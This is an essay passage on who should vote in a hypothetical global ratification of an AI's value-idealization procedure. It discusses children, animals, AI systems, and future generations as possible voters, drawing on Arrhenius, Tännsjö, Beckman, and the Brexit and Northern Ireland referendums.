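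Even a rich state with good records has trouble finding out how many people are in this position. In 2025 Italy let people vote away from home if they were working, studying or having medical treatment in another province. They had to apply with supporting documents at least 35 days ahead. On the citizenship question, 59,540 people voted this way. According to an earlier official estimate based on 2018 data, about 4.9 million adults worked or studied outside their home province, so about 1.2 per cent of them would have used the scheme.

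But the Ministero dell'Interno does not trust that denominator, because if these voters had turned out at the national rate of about 30 per cent, there would be only a little over 200,000 of them. The denominator is more than twenty times that figure, even in a country that records where nearly everyone officially lives. In places without population registers, anyone organizing a vote would be guessing at the denominator.

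People who can reach a polling station but cannot vote freely are a harder problem, because they do cast ballots, and those ballots add to their government's power. Throwing out every ballot from a country without free voting would punish people for having a bad government and exclude them from a decision they may need more than most.

### Children and their parents

Most countries set the voting age at 18, but Austria lowered it to 16 in 2007, and Scotland let 16- and 17-year-olds vote in its 2014 independence referendum. Like a ratifying vote, that referendum was a single decision meant to last.

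Mina could live under the chosen procedure for eighty years but has no vote. Ana, who is 91, will vote and die before the AI does anything. If votes should follow stakes, Mina has the stronger claim to one. The usual reason for excluding children, that they don't know what is good for them, is weak here, since the procedures on the ballot exist because adults often don't know either. A better reason is that voters have to understand what they are choosing between, and a six-year-old can't tell light correction from full extrapolation. But many 16-year-olds could, and nobody proposes to test whether adults can.

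Lowering the voting age to 16 would add more than 250 million people worldwide and leave more than two billion without a vote. Including them too would require someone to vote on their behalf. Under Demeny voting, named after the demographer Paul Demeny, who suggested it in 1986, parents cast a proxy vote for each child, with each parent usually casting half. Parents already choose their children's schools, medicine and religion, and most care more about their child's future than any official would.

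The standard objection to giving parents proxy votes for their children is that parents will vote their own values. Suppose two towns have 100 adults each. One favours community reflection and has 300 children, and the other favours full extrapolation and has 50. Without proxy votes the towns tie. With them, community reflection wins by 400 votes to 150, although no child has been consulted. Proxy votes can change the result only when parents vote differently from other adults, which is also when it is most doubtful whose opinion those votes express.

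Parents may also be voting on how much of themselves the AI should preserve in their children. Suppose Mina's father supports the code that forbids women to travel alone. He votes for community reflection, under which the AI would work from that code, and adds half a vote on Mina's behalf. Kezia would have cancelled that half vote with her own, but she could not reach the polls. He may sincerely believe that he is voting for Mina's good.

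When a parent refuses a child a blood transfusion, a doctor can go to court, but no one can appeal a vote that a parent casts for a child by secret ballot. This weakens the possible reply that we already let parents make mistakes of this size. The organizers might instead appoint guardians to vote for children, but a guardian would need her own view of what is good for Mina. Proxies for people not yet born would face the same difficulty and couldn't talk to the people they represent.

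### Whether being idealized makes up for having no vote

Mina could still influence what the AI does if the AI followed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV's extrapolation base includes young children and uncontacted tribes, even though, according to Arbital, they cannot "vote for or against anything" in their present state.

Mina's place in the base is worth a good deal. One ballot among billions will almost certainly change nothing, while in the base a strong wish may count for more than several weak ones. Her place also doesn't depend on what her father thinks. If she had to give up either the ballot or the place, she might be wise to give up the ballot.

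But the value of her place in the base depends on how well the method idealizes her, and other people are voting on that method. CEV, for example, would give people more control over themselves, and Arbital concedes that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. An adult's settled commitments offer some guidance on that question, but Mina has hardly any such commitments.

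The procedures on the sample menu would treat a newborn baby very differently from one another. Light correction would change almost nothing, since a baby wants milk and warmth and is not mistaken about either. Full extrapolation would require the AI to imagine years of learning that have not happened, and the result may depend on which childhood it imagines. Community reflection would use the standards of the people she was born among in place of views she has not yet formed. A member of an uncontacted tribe presents a related problem. If the AI works out what he would want if he knew everything it knows, it consults a hypothetical version of him who knows about the outside world, even though his isolation may be what he most wants to keep.

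A smaller case on Arbital shows how much freedom the method leaves. Someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three at once and see what she picks, or work out which she would enjoy most. He could also let her choose her own toppings and check only that nothing is poisonous, or predict what she would ask for after learning that her preferences are circular. All of these are sensible, but they may produce different pizzas. Someone who gets the wrong pizza can complain, but if Mina's love of her family conflicts with her wish to leave home, other people will have decided how the AI resolves the conflict.

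The rule for combining people's values matters as well. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in one such rule. Under that rule, everyone's idealized self bargains over the future, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99 per cent, the lottery means a 99 per cent chance of heaven, worth 1, and a 1 per cent chance of hell, worth −100, which averages slightly below zero. They would do better to let the 1 per cent use all the world's resources in return for a promise not to create hell. Everyone in this example is in the base and has an equal chance in the lottery, but being included does almost all of them no good. Yudkowsky agrees that bargaining should not start from such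 a lottery.

A person in the base without a vote has her values counted but has no say in how she is idealized. Other people decide which of her wishes are mistakes, whose standards the AI reasons from, and how it settles her conflicts with everyone else. Her idealized self cannot supply the missing consent, because each procedure would produce a different idealized version of her, and each version might approve of the procedure that produced it.

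No single adult has much say over this either, but adults can organize, and a campaigner who wants their votes has to tell them how a procedure would treat them. The campaigner loses no votes by failing to explain it to Mina, because she can't vote.

### Animals and AI systems

The goat's claim is more disputed than Mina's. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg, who have asked whether an AI could ever belong to the people of a democracy, distinguish three kinds of condition for membership. The first is relational, meaning that the decision affects or binds the candidate. The second is patiency, which means roughly that things can go well or badly for the candidate in a way that matters morally. The third is agency, the capacity to act and take part. They think the usual principles of inclusion put too much weight on the first condition and neglect the other two.

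Human adults normally have agency (they can take part in a decision), have patiency (things can go well or badly for them), and would be affected by a powerful AI, so nobody has to decide which of the three is essential. A goat can suffer and would be affected, but it cannot take part in a decision. Some AI systems can discuss the options on the ballot more fluently than most voters, but it is uncertain whether anything can go well or badly for them. If agency is essential, the goat is excluded, and so is a newborn baby, unless the prospect of growing up counts. If patiency is enough, the goat has a claim that only a proxy could exercise, and the AI system's claim depends on a very hard, unsettled question about its experience.

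AI systems also raise a practical problem. An owner can quickly run a thousand copies of one, all trained by the same developer. Giving each copy a vote would be like Demeny voting, which gives parents votes on behalf of their children, if parents could have as many children as they could afford and choose their opinions. Allowing one vote per model would stop copies from adding votes, but a developer could still gain votes by training slightly different models.

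An AI could take proper account of animals without giving them a vote. One alternative to CEV would therefore idealize the values of all sentient beings. The argument for it begins with exclusions that nobody would accept, such as an AI that idealized only the values of its developer's chief executive, or only those of men. On reflection, those included might care about everyone else as much as themselves, but the people left out would be foolish to rely on that. Under CEV, animals would have to rely on humans in the same way. Their odds look worse, because people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves and already keep and kill animals in miserable conditions for very little benefit.

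The harm could also be enormous. A civilization with a powerful AI might spread wildlife to other planets, and with it the hunger and disease of life in the wild, or run detailed simulations whose inhabitants can suffer. Supporters of the wider base think even a modest chance of this is a very strong reason to include such beings, though they accept that other considerations could outweigh it.

Arbital replies that idealized animals might want very strange things, and could outvote humanity to choose a world in which they become god-emperors ruling over other suffering animals. Farmed chickens alone outnumber people by about three to one, so being outvoted is a real possibility. Arbital also argues that most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide everything else, so a small minority that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

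A vegan might ask why she should have to use her influence to protect animals when justice requires protecting them anyway. Arbital answers that other people disagree with her about justice, and the programmers have no particular reason to take her side. That is fair between humans but less obviously fair to the animals, whose safety would depend on how many people cared about them and what else those people wanted. In Arbital's own example, a slave-owning majority might enjoy cruelty enough to override a minority that hates it.

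The remaining reply is that animals are not sponsoring the project and cannot get angry or withdraw their support if it ignores them. Mina cannot do so either, but Arbital would still include her because leaving her out would be shabby and because she will live in the future the AI shapes. Both reasons also apply to the goat.

A firmer reason for treating them differently is that idealizing Mina at least resembles the growing up and learning she will do anyway. It is hard to say what a goat would want after considering every argument, because a creature that could follow the arguments would be very unlike a goat. The AI could avoid this problem by giving weight to animals' welfare without extrapolating their wishes, and the organizers could include a version of each procedure that does so among the options. Human voters would then decide whether to choose it. This approach is less useful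 for digital minds, because the ones with most to fear from a bad choice do not exist yet.

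## Future generations

In the earlier timetable, Chloe is born after the AI starts work, yet she has more at stake in the ratifying vote than most voters. Many people will soon be in her position. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, people born after the vote will outnumber everyone alive today in less than seventy years.

The argument for giving them a say has three premises:

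1. People whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
2. The choice of procedure will affect the interests of people not yet born.
3. People not yet born can have a say through proxies.

Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, examines an argument that accepts the first two premises, denies the third, and concludes that the all-affected principle demands the impossible. He doesn't think the principle's supporters can avoid this conclusion by including only the affected people who are able to take part, because those left out might have the most at stake, and the decision would then be biased towards those included. He remarks that if some people have to be left out, it might be better to include nobody. He instead defends the principle by denying the second premise.

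### Affecting later people and governing them

A decision affects a person in a causal sense if it changes something they have an interest in, and almost any decision about a worldwide AI would do that. *Political Representation of Future Generations* (Zwarthoed, 2018) also describes a legal sense, suggested by Ludvig Beckman, in which a decision affects a person if it defines their legal entitlements, duties and benefits. In this sense, today's laws do not affect later generations, because each generation can change the laws it inherits.

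Beckman has defended similar doubts for years. In *Power and future people's freedom* (2016), he argues that people who suffer from climate change are not thereby dominated by those who caused it. In *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power* (2023), he denies that democratic decisions must always include future people to be legitimate. The philosopher Axel Gosseries holds that today's decisions govern future people. Beckman replies in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future* (2025) that placing burdens on people is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing them. He considers de facto authority more important, which means roughly that people actually treat someone's orders as binding. He thinks one generation is unlikely to have such authority over another it never meets.

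These doubts are persuasive for ordinary laws. A parliament that passed a bad law in 1900 could not stop its successors from repealing it in 2000. But an AI might still be applying the winning procedure in year 150, and might treat attempts to replace it as mistakes to correct. The voters of year 0 would then have nearly the authority that Beckman thinks the dead lack. If people in year 150 could easily switch to another procedure, his doubts would apply again, and those people would have less need of proxies in the year 0 vote.

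### Voting for people who are not here

Some people would reply that only agents can hold a vote, because voting is an action and the unborn do not act. Arrhenius points out that future people will probably be as competent as present voters, and that the only thing keeping them from taking part is that they are not around yet. In that respect they are more like a sailor at sea on polling day than like a goat. But the sailor can tell his proxy how to vote and complain afterwards if the proxy ignores him. Tännsjö thinks that people who never have to answer to their constituents do not represent them in the usual political sense.

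Zwarthoed answers that a proxy for future people should act as a trustee, using her own judgement about what is good for them. Because future people cannot supervise her, the safeguard is to choose her carefully, as people do with judges and nannies. Beckman also accepts that someone can sometimes legitimately claim to represent a person who has not authorized them. Lawrence and Reder (2025) draw on the all-affected principle to support proxies for future people at the international level, which is where a ratifying vote would need them.

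A trustee voting on behalf of future generations can be fairly sure that people in two hundred years will need clean air, clean water and nutritious food. That is enough for a debate about pollution. But to vote on how AI should idealize human values, she would also have to know how much those people will care about tradition, and that may depend on which idealization procedure wins.

The living would also have to choose the trustees. They may choose badly if they care little about later people, and if they care a great deal, trustees may be unnecessary. Zwarthoed replies that people can come to care more when they have to justify their choices to someone who represents future people. That could happen over many years in a parliament, but a single ballot would leave less time for it.

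### Who is born depends on who wins

Every person grows from one particular egg and one particular sperm. If your parents had conceived a month later, their child would have been a different person, just as a brother or sister is. So small changes in when people meet, marry or have sex affect who exists.

Suppose the AI clears the traffic on Chloe's father's route home under light correction, but leaves it alone under community reflection. He gets home at a different time, so her parents conceive at a different moment, and under community reflection they have a son instead of Chloe. That son later marries someone Chloe would never have met. Derek Parfit, whom Tännsjö quotes, considered two economic policies that would make only a slight difference to living standards. He thought it plausible that after three centuries, nobody living in the community would have been born whichever policy was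 chosen. A powerful AI would change people's lives far more than the choice between those policies would.

To illustrate the non-identity problem, imagine that Noor is born in year 200 under community reflection. She has a good life, but her community's code forbids her to travel alone. Under full extrapolation, women would have been free to travel alone, but Noor would never have existed. So she cannot say that the voters made her worse off. Nobody else in year 200 can say it either, even if the people who would have lived under full extrapolation would have had much better lives.

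Tännsjö uses it against the second premise by sorting future people into three groups. Necessary people will exist whichever way a decision goes, and the decision can affect them, but after a couple of generations there are hardly any. Actual people, such as Noor, exist because of the decision, so it does not make them better or worse off. Merely possible people would have existed if the decision had gone the other way, but they never do, so it cannot affect them. Tännsjö concludes that major political decisions do not affect distant generations, so the all-affected principle does not require including them.

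If he is right, the people with a stake in the menu are those already alive, those conceived but not yet born (about 100 million at present birth rates), and those who will be born in the next few decades whichever procedure wins, whose number falls rapidly from year to year. Chloe, born only a year after the AI starts work, may already fall outside these groups.

Many people find this hard to believe. Someone objected to Tännsjö that future people, whoever they turn out to be, will all have an interest in our not leaving nuclear waste where it harms them. He answers that none of them would have existed without the policy that left the waste there, so it has not made any of them worse off if their lives are worth living. He doubts that they can share an interest that none of them has individually. He still thinks leaving the waste would be wrong, but not because it would make anyone worse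 off.

Carter, in *Can We Harm Future People?*, replies that the non-identity argument works only if we stop looking at moral agents as individuals. Tännsjö concedes that if you hide a can of poisoned food, and someone finds it many generations later and dies, you have harmed her, but he thinks such cases have little relevance to large political decisions. Partridge, in *The Future*, also thinks Carter misses the point. Partridge would accept that the argument is valid but, because its conclusion is absurd, reject the premise that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for somebody.

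That may be the best reply in ethics, but it does not give Noor a vote. The all-affected principle gives people a say because a decision affects them. If a choice can be wrong without being bad for anyone, voters have a reason to avoid it, but there may be no particular person they should have consulted. Tännsjö draws the same conclusion, and wants present voters to decide questions about the distant future by looking for the morally right answer instead of adding up interests.

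Present voters have a mixed record of looking after future generations. According to *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, democracies do better than autocracies at preserving forests, keeping public finances sustainable and educating young children, but they also tend to prefer policies that bring quick benefits.

There are two other ways of including Noor that do not require comparing her life with never having existed, and one appeals to rights. Future people have no rights yet, but they will once they are born, and people alive now could set up a world in which someone violates those rights. If women have a right to travel alone, Noor has a complaint even though she is glad to be alive. The appeal to rights helps only people whose lives fall below some minimum, and supporters of the rival procedures would disagree about whether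 that minimum includes travelling alone.

The second appeals to democracy as a way of taking turns. *Democratic Representation, Environmental Justice, and Future People* argues that anyone who takes a turn at governing agrees in principle to let others govern afterwards, including people not yet born. Whoever comes next is entitled to the next turn. This is a good reason for the voters of year 0 not to choose something that nobody can change, but a weaker reason to give Noor a proxy in year 0, when it is not yet her turn.

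### Guardian angels and total utilitarianism

In a chapter of Bowman's collection, Arrhenius asks what would happen if future people had perfect proxies. He imagines that each possible future person has a guardian angel who knows what is good for that person and votes for it. Because this thought experiment concerns an ideal, it sets aside the difficulty of finding such proxies.

An angel faces an odd choice when the person she represents would exist under only one of the options. Arrhenius considers both the view that existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing and the view that it can't. On the first view, which he takes up first, the angel votes for a procedure that would give that person a life worth living and against one that would give them a life worse than never existing.

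Otherwise Arrhenius keeps Brighouse and Fleurbaey's stake-weighted votes, and adds that if someone would exist under only one option, her stake is how well or badly her life would go there. The result follows in a few steps:

1. Let I(x) again be how well a person fares under procedure x, but count it as 0 if she never exists under x. An angel whose charge would live only under x, at level 8, then has 8 − 0 = 8 votes for x. If the level were −3, the angel would have 3 votes against x.
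2. As before, x's lead over y is the total of I(x) minus the total of I(y), but the totals now include every possible future person.
3. Someone who never exists under x adds nothing to x's total. So x wins exactly when the people who would ever live under x have more welfare in total than the people who would ever live under y.

This is how total utilitarianism ranks outcomes. The best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, whether it comes from a few very good lives or many poor ones. So a theory about sharing power fairly gives the same ranking as a theory about how many people there should be. Arrhenius notes that the result holds even if some people vote for the outcome with the highest total welfare instead of the one that is best for them.

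Here is a small example, with invented figures:

| | People | Welfare of each under full extrapolation | Welfare of each under community reflection | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive now | 4 | 10 | 6 | 16 for full extrapolation |
| Born only under full extrapolation | 5 | 8 | never exist | 40 for full extrapolation |
| Born only under community reflection | 30 | never exist | 2 | 60 for community reflection |

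Community reflection wins by 60 votes to 56. The 4-vote margin matches the difference in total welfare, which is 84 under community reflection and 80 under full extrapolation. All four living people vote for full extrapolation. The winning votes come from the angels of 30 people whose lives would be barely worth living, and who would not exist if full extrapolation won.

The weighted vote leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living has a higher total wellbeing. Tännsjö compares ten billion very happy people with eleven billion people whose lives are barely worth living. With one vote each, the angels of the eleven billion would win. Weighted votes prevent this unless the second group is much larger. If a very happy life is worth 100 and a barely good one is worth 1, the second group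 needs slightly more than a trillion people to win.

Arrhenius says we could take this as proof that the scheme is absurd, or as a new argument for the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö, a total utilitarian, accepts the repugnant conclusion but finds the angels too fanciful to be a helpful model of democracy. Someone who isn't already a utilitarian has more reason to doubt the angels than to change her view of population ethics. The angels of people who never come to exist have full voting power, and it is hard to see who would be wronged if we ignored them.

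If existing cannot be better or worse than never existing, the angels of people who would live under only one option have no stake in the result. In the example, only the four living people have a stake, and full extrapolation wins by 16 votes to 0. More generally, Arrhenius finds that weighted votes then favor the option with the greater total welfare for people who would exist under both. Since most people in the distant future would exist under only one option, he expects that the living would usually decide the vote.

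This answer causes trouble when there are three procedures, because different people count in each comparison. Suppose each of three future people would exist under only two of them:

- Person 1 would have 2 units under full extrapolation and 1 under community reflection.
- Person 2 would have 2 under community reflection and 1 under light correction.
- Person 3 would have 2 under light correction and 1 under full extrapolation.

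If nobody else has a stake, full extrapolation beats community reflection, community reflection beats light correction, and light correction beats full extrapolation. The weighted votes form a cycle, which cannot happen when the same people count in every comparison.

### Equal votes, discounts, seats and vetoes

Voters who want to include future people without letting them dominate the vote could give the proxies for future people less power. The table applies several rules to the small example.

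| Rule | Full extrapolation | Community reflection |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per living person or angel | 9 | 30 |
| Votes weighted by stake | 56 | 60 |
| Votes weighted by stake, with angels at half weight | 36 | 30 |
| Angels share 5 per cent of the vote | at least 95% | at most 5% |

Full extrapolation wins if each angel's vote counts for less than four fifths of a living person's. The organizers can therefore choose the winner in this example by setting the discount on the angels' votes.

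The designers of the vote might give a person's vote less weight the later she is born. Suppose 130 million people are born every year indefinitely, and each person's vote loses a fixed percentage of its weight for every year until her birth. At 1 per cent a year, future people have the equivalent of about 13 billion full votes, against roughly 8.2 billion for the living. At 3 per cent, they have about 4.3 billion. The living have a majority only if the rate is above about 1.6 per cent.

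A rate that high is hard to justify. At 2 per cent, Noor's vote in year 200 would count for less than a fiftieth of Luka's, although her life is no less important. A better reason for discounting is that humanity may not survive to year 200. But even if the chance of extinction were one in a thousand every year, discounting for that alone would leave future people with about 130 billion votes, 16 times as many as the living. That total includes only the people who would be born under one procedure, whereas Arrhenius's angels also vote on behalf of those who would be born under the others.

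Reserving a fixed share of seats for representatives of future people avoids these calculations. Kristian Ekeli, as Zwarthoed reports, proposes reserving 5 per cent of the seats in a parliament. Every citizen would have a second vote to elect these representatives, and a large enough majority of them could delay a harmful law for two years or until the next election. Andrew Dobson would instead let people with a strong concern for the environment choose the representatives. Ekeli objects that environmentalists have too narrow a range of views.

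In a ratifying vote between two procedures, a block of proxies for future people with 5 per cent of the votes could change the result only if the winner had less than about 52.6 per cent support among the living. If the living elected the proxies, the block might not change even a result that close, because voters who think full extrapolation is best would probably choose proxies who think it is best for posterity too. Future people's interests give no reason to set their share at 5 per cent instead of 1 or 50.

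Proxies could have a veto instead of votes. Zwarthoed describes a proposal by Dennis Thompson, modelled on the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could veto laws on behalf of the common people. Randomly chosen citizens would have the same power on behalf of future generations. In the ratifying vote, the veto would have to be limited to narrow grounds. If a majority of the angels in the example could veto anything, the 30 would block full extrapolation because it prevents them from existing. A panel of proxies could more sensibly block a procedure that risked making people's lives not worth living, or one that later people could not change.

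How much power the proxies should have also depends on why people want them. Zwarthoed separates an argument from justice, in which representation is a means to a fair division of benefits between generations, from an argument from democracy, in which future people are due a share of power. An advisory panel would satisfy the argument from justice if it protected future people as well as proxies with decision-making power would, but it would not satisfy the argument from democracy.

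### Offices for future generations

Real institutions have mostly been closer to advisers. In 2007 Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for future generations, and the first holder took office in 2008. He could investigate complaints about the environment, comment on bills and intervene in court cases. According to Zwarthoed, holders of the post must have a law degree and an excellent academic record on the environment, and may not hold another job or political office. In 2012, under a new constitution, a deputy to the general ombudsman replaced the separate office, with weaker powers.

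In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations, who could ask for time to comment on bills. It did not replace him when his five-year term ended. In both countries, politicians who answered to present voters could remove or weaken the office, and future people could not object.

A 2015 law in Wales created a commissioner for future generations and requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner advises these bodies, reviews their decisions and makes recommendations. The bodies must take reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless they have a good reason not to or choose another way to address the problem. They must also publish their response, which can embarrass them, but the commissioner cannot veto their plans.

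These officials usually deal with questions such as whether a river will be clean in fifty years, which scientists can help answer. A commissioner choosing between the three procedures would have much less evidence. She could usefully ask how hard it would be for later people to change the winning procedure, because she could see that they might want to change it without knowing what their values will be.

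### People who approve of whatever made them

Even a well-informed, well-meaning representative of future generations would have trouble with the ratifying vote, because the winning procedure may change what those generations value. Under light correction, children would grow up with an AI that does what they want as long as they have their facts right, and they might come to find any further interference insulting. Under community reflection, they would learn their community's customs from people who had thought those customs through with the AI's help. Under full extrapolation, they might get used to changing their minds after long arguments and pity anyone who had not.

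Suppose researchers predict that in year 100, 90 per cent of people will approve of the procedure they live under, whichever of the three it is. This prediction would give voters no reason to choose one procedure over another, because supporters of each could equally claim that future generations agree with them.

The weighted votes of Arrhenius's angels would not help. If welfare means getting what you want, a procedure can gain votes by producing people who are easy to satisfy because they want very little. If welfare means something else, the organizers have to define it.

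This problem would remain even if the same children were born whichever procedure won, because they would still be raised differently. It also undermines a more hopeful reply to the non-identity problem. Tännsjö supposes that later people with worthwhile lives would be happy with the decision that produced them, so their representatives would report approval whatever the living decided. But someone whose parents met as refugees can be glad to exist and still think the war was a terrible mistake. Noor could condemn community reflection in the same way, though she may be less likely to do so if the procedure has shaped her values.

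Predicted consent has some value in other cases. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would probably agree, given what they cared about before the operation. If the operation also made people grateful for operations, the patient's later gratitude would be poor evidence that it had been right to operate. Noor has no values from before the vote to consult, so we can predict only what she would think after growing up under one procedure or another.

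Rejecting every procedure that shapes people's values would be too strict, because every upbringing shapes them. Rose argues in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations* that the living will always affect later generations, and that demanding complete self-determination for them is self-contradictory. He recommends an attitude of "reflective paternalism". For the ratifying vote, this might mean accepting that the result will influence Noor, and choosing a procedure that leaves her able to find out how it did.

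Her approval would be better evidence if it survived that discovery. When she was an adult, someone independent of the AI could tell her how it had influenced her schooling and community, which other procedures had been on the ballot, and what people would probably have valued under them, and then ask whether she still approved. Suppose approval fell from 90 to 85 per cent under one procedure and from 90 to 30 per cent under another. Much of the approval for the second procedure would have depended on people not knowing how it worked, which counts against it by almost anyone's standards.

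A procedure could still pass the test by teaching people not to care where their values came from. The test also isn't neutral. Asking what Noor would think if she had all the facts and had heard about the alternatives is close to full extrapolation, and her community's elders might say that a good person does not treat her loyalties as hypotheses. Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it, because if the people a procedure has shaped reject it once they understand it, their upbringing can hardly explain why.

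Voters would learn more if people raised under each procedure also judged the other two. If informed people from all three worlds mostly preferred light correction, for example, that would be a strong point in its favour, because two of the three groups would not have been brought up to prefer it. In year 0, voters could only forecast these judgments, perhaps with the developers' own AI. Noor's actual refusal in year 200 would matter only if she could still change the procedure. If the forecast showed each group preferring the procedure it grew up with, it would not help voters choose.

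## When the choice of electorate settles the result

If people raised under different procedures would each prefer the one they grew up with, the organizers could change the winner by changing how many votes each group gets. Frederick Whelan, who named the boundary problem, made a similar point about democratic decisions in general. In a passage that Arrhenius quotes, he calls the prior decision about who may vote "determinative of the ensuing substantive decision".

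Someone who says that the choice of electorate settles the result might mean only that it influences the result, which is nearly always true, since a different set of voters will at least produce a different margin. They might mean that it determines the result, because one group would choose one option and a larger group another, so the outcome is settled once officials have drawn up the roll. Or they might be accusing somebody of picking the electorate to get a particular result, though an electorate can determine a result without anyone having intended it to.

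In March 1973, voters in Northern Ireland chose between staying in the United Kingdom and joining a united Ireland. Ward (2024), in *Taking the Border Out of Politics*, reports that 98.9 per cent voted to stay, on a turnout of 58.7 per cent. Nationalists expected to lose and had organized a boycott. But about 58 per cent of all registered voters chose the UK, so that side would still have won if everyone who didn't vote had voted for a united Ireland.

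Supporters of the union would have been only about a fifth of the voters on the island as a whole, because the Republic had roughly twice Northern Ireland's population. The border therefore settled the result if most people in the Republic wanted unity. Ward writes that consent to the union "seemed predetermined" when the border was drawn in 1921, because it gave unionists a large majority. Showing that someone drew the border for that purpose requires evidence about motives, and there is some. Unionist leaders had settled for six of Ulster's nine counties partly because their majority across all nine would have been thin.

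### One menu and three electorates

In this invented example, 100 living people and 150 proxies for future people rank the sample procedures as follows.

| Group | Number | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer countries | 12 | Full extrapolation | Light correction | Community reflection |
| Developer countries | 8 | Light correction | Full extrapolation | Community reflection |
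| Other countries | 45 | Community reflection | Light correction | Full extrapolation |
| Other countries | 20 | Full extrapolation | Light correction | Community reflection |
| Other countries | 15 | Light correction | Full extrapolation | Community reflection |
| Future proxies | 150 | Community reflection | Light correction | Full extrapolation |

The organizers compare the procedures two at a time, and the winner is the one that beats both of the others.

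| Electorate | Full extrapolation against light correction | Full extrapolation against community reflection | Light correction against community reflection | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer countries (20) | 12–8 | 20–0 | 20–0 | Full extrapolation |
| Everyone alive (100) | 32–68 | 55–45 | 55–45 | Light correction |
| Everyone alive and the proxies (250) | 32–218 | 55–195 | 55–195 | Community reflection |

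Each voter's preferences are the same in every row, and no row produces a majority cycle. Supporters of each procedure can point to an electorate in which it wins a majority against each of its two rivals.

Black's median voter theorem explains how this happens. The options can be placed on a line, with full extrapolation at one end, light correction in the middle and community reflection at the other end. Every ranking in the example is single-peaked on this line, so the median voter's favourite wins. In the developer countries, that favourite is full extrapolation. Of the other 80 people, 45 like community reflection best, and adding all 80 moves the median to light correction. Adding the 150 proxies then moves it to community reflection, though 11 would be enough for community reflection to beat light correction by 56 to 55.

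The 12 developer-country voters who want full extrapolation therefore have a reason to keep everyone else out. They would have another reason even if they didn't know what the newcomers wanted. Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that extending the vote dilutes the power of those who already have it. Each developer-country voter has one of 20 votes in the smallest electorate and one of 250 in the largest. The eight who prefer light correction are in a more awkward position, because including the other 80 people would take away most of their power but get them the procedure they want.

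The result depends on the counting rule as well as the electorate. If the 100 living people chose the procedure with the most first choices, community reflection would win with 45, although the other 55 people like it least. If the organizers instead eliminated the procedure with the fewest first choices and held a run-off, light correction would be eliminated with 23. Those 23 voters prefer full extrapolation to community reflection, so full extrapolation would win by 55 to 45. Each of the three procedures therefore wins under some familiar rule, with the same people voting.

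### A test for two options

When there are only two options, a short formula shows how much an exclusion could matter. Let s be the share of people whom the organizers include, p the support for an option among them, and q its support among the people they exclude. If everybody voted, total support would be sp + (1 − s)q. Subtracting p from this gives

total support − p = (1 − s)(q − p).

So leaving people out changes the level of support greatly only when there are many of them and they disagree with the people who vote. In the invented example, the developer countries have a fifth of the living population, and 60 per cent of their people prefer full extrapolation to light correction. Only 20 of the other 80 people agree, so q is 0.25. By the formula, including them changes support by 0.8 × (0.25 − 0.6), or −0.28, from 60 per cent to 32 per cent, as in the table.

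Organizers often won't know q, at least until someone polls the people left out. They can still work out the worst case, in which everyone they excluded opposes the winner. Total support is then sp. A majority is therefore safe, whatever the excluded people think, only if sp is more than one half. Here is the calculation for an option that wins 60 per cent of the votes cast:

| Share of people included | Total support if all the excluded oppose it | Total support if all the excluded favour it | Safe? |
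|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 12 per cent | 92 per cent | No |
| 90 per cent | 54 per cent | 64 per cent | Yes |

A 60 to 40 victory in an electorate that includes one fifth of all people is very weak evidence of what everyone would choose, because support below 47.5 per cent among the excluded would overturn it. If the electorate included nine tenths of all people, the same victory would stand however the remaining tenth voted.

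A result is safe if the winning option would keep its majority even if everyone left out of the vote opposed it. An option with 60 per cent support is safe only if the electorate includes more than five sixths of the people, and even a unanimous electorate has to include more than half. No result from a vote in the United States and China alone could be safe, because the two countries contain about a fifth of humanity. Adults are about 71 per cent of everyone alive. If all of them voted, the winner would need about 71 per cent of their votes to keep its majority if every child opposed it. If the organizers also count everyone who will be born in the next seventy years, the living become a minority, and no result among them is safe.

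The test also works when votes have different weights, if s is the included people's share of the voting power. If there are three procedures to choose from, the winner has to pass the test against each of the other two.

If a result fails the test, the excluded people could have changed it, though they would not necessarily have done so. Anyone defending the result therefore needs either evidence about what those people think or a good reason for leaving them out.

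### The Brexit electorate

Arrhenius lists Britain's departure from the European Union among the disputes that raise the boundary problem in practice. In the referendum of June 2016, 17,410,742 people voted to leave and 16,141,241 voted to remain, a margin of 1.27 million. More than that number of additional voters, all choosing Remain, would have reversed the result. With 51.9 per cent of the vote, Leave's victory would be safe only if the electorate included more than 96.4 per cent of everyone who might have claimed a vote.

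Several groups affected by the outcome could not vote. The voting age was 18, which excluded about 1.5 million people aged 16 and 17. Most citizens of other EU countries living in Britain could not vote, though Irish, Maltese and Cypriot citizens could. British citizens who had lived abroad for more than 15 years were also excluded. The table uses round numbers of 2.5 million adult EU citizens and one million long-term emigrants, though the number of emigrants is particularly uncertain. Their assumed turnout is the national rate of 72 per cent.

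| Groups added | Extra votes | Share for Remain needed to reverse the result |
|---|---|---|
| 16- and 17-year-olds | 1.1 million | Impossible |
| EU citizens | 1.8 million | 85 per cent |
| Both | 2.9 million | 72 per cent |
| Both, and long-term emigrants | 3.6 million | 68 per cent |

The teenagers could not have reversed the result on their own, but the three groups together could have. A 68 per cent share for Remain is plausible, because Remain led comfortably in polls of the youngest adults and EU citizens had an obvious interest in keeping their rights. But people who have just gained the vote often don't use it. If only half of the five million had voted, Remain would have needed about three quarters of their votes. The choice of electorate may well have decided the result in 2016, though nobody can be certain.

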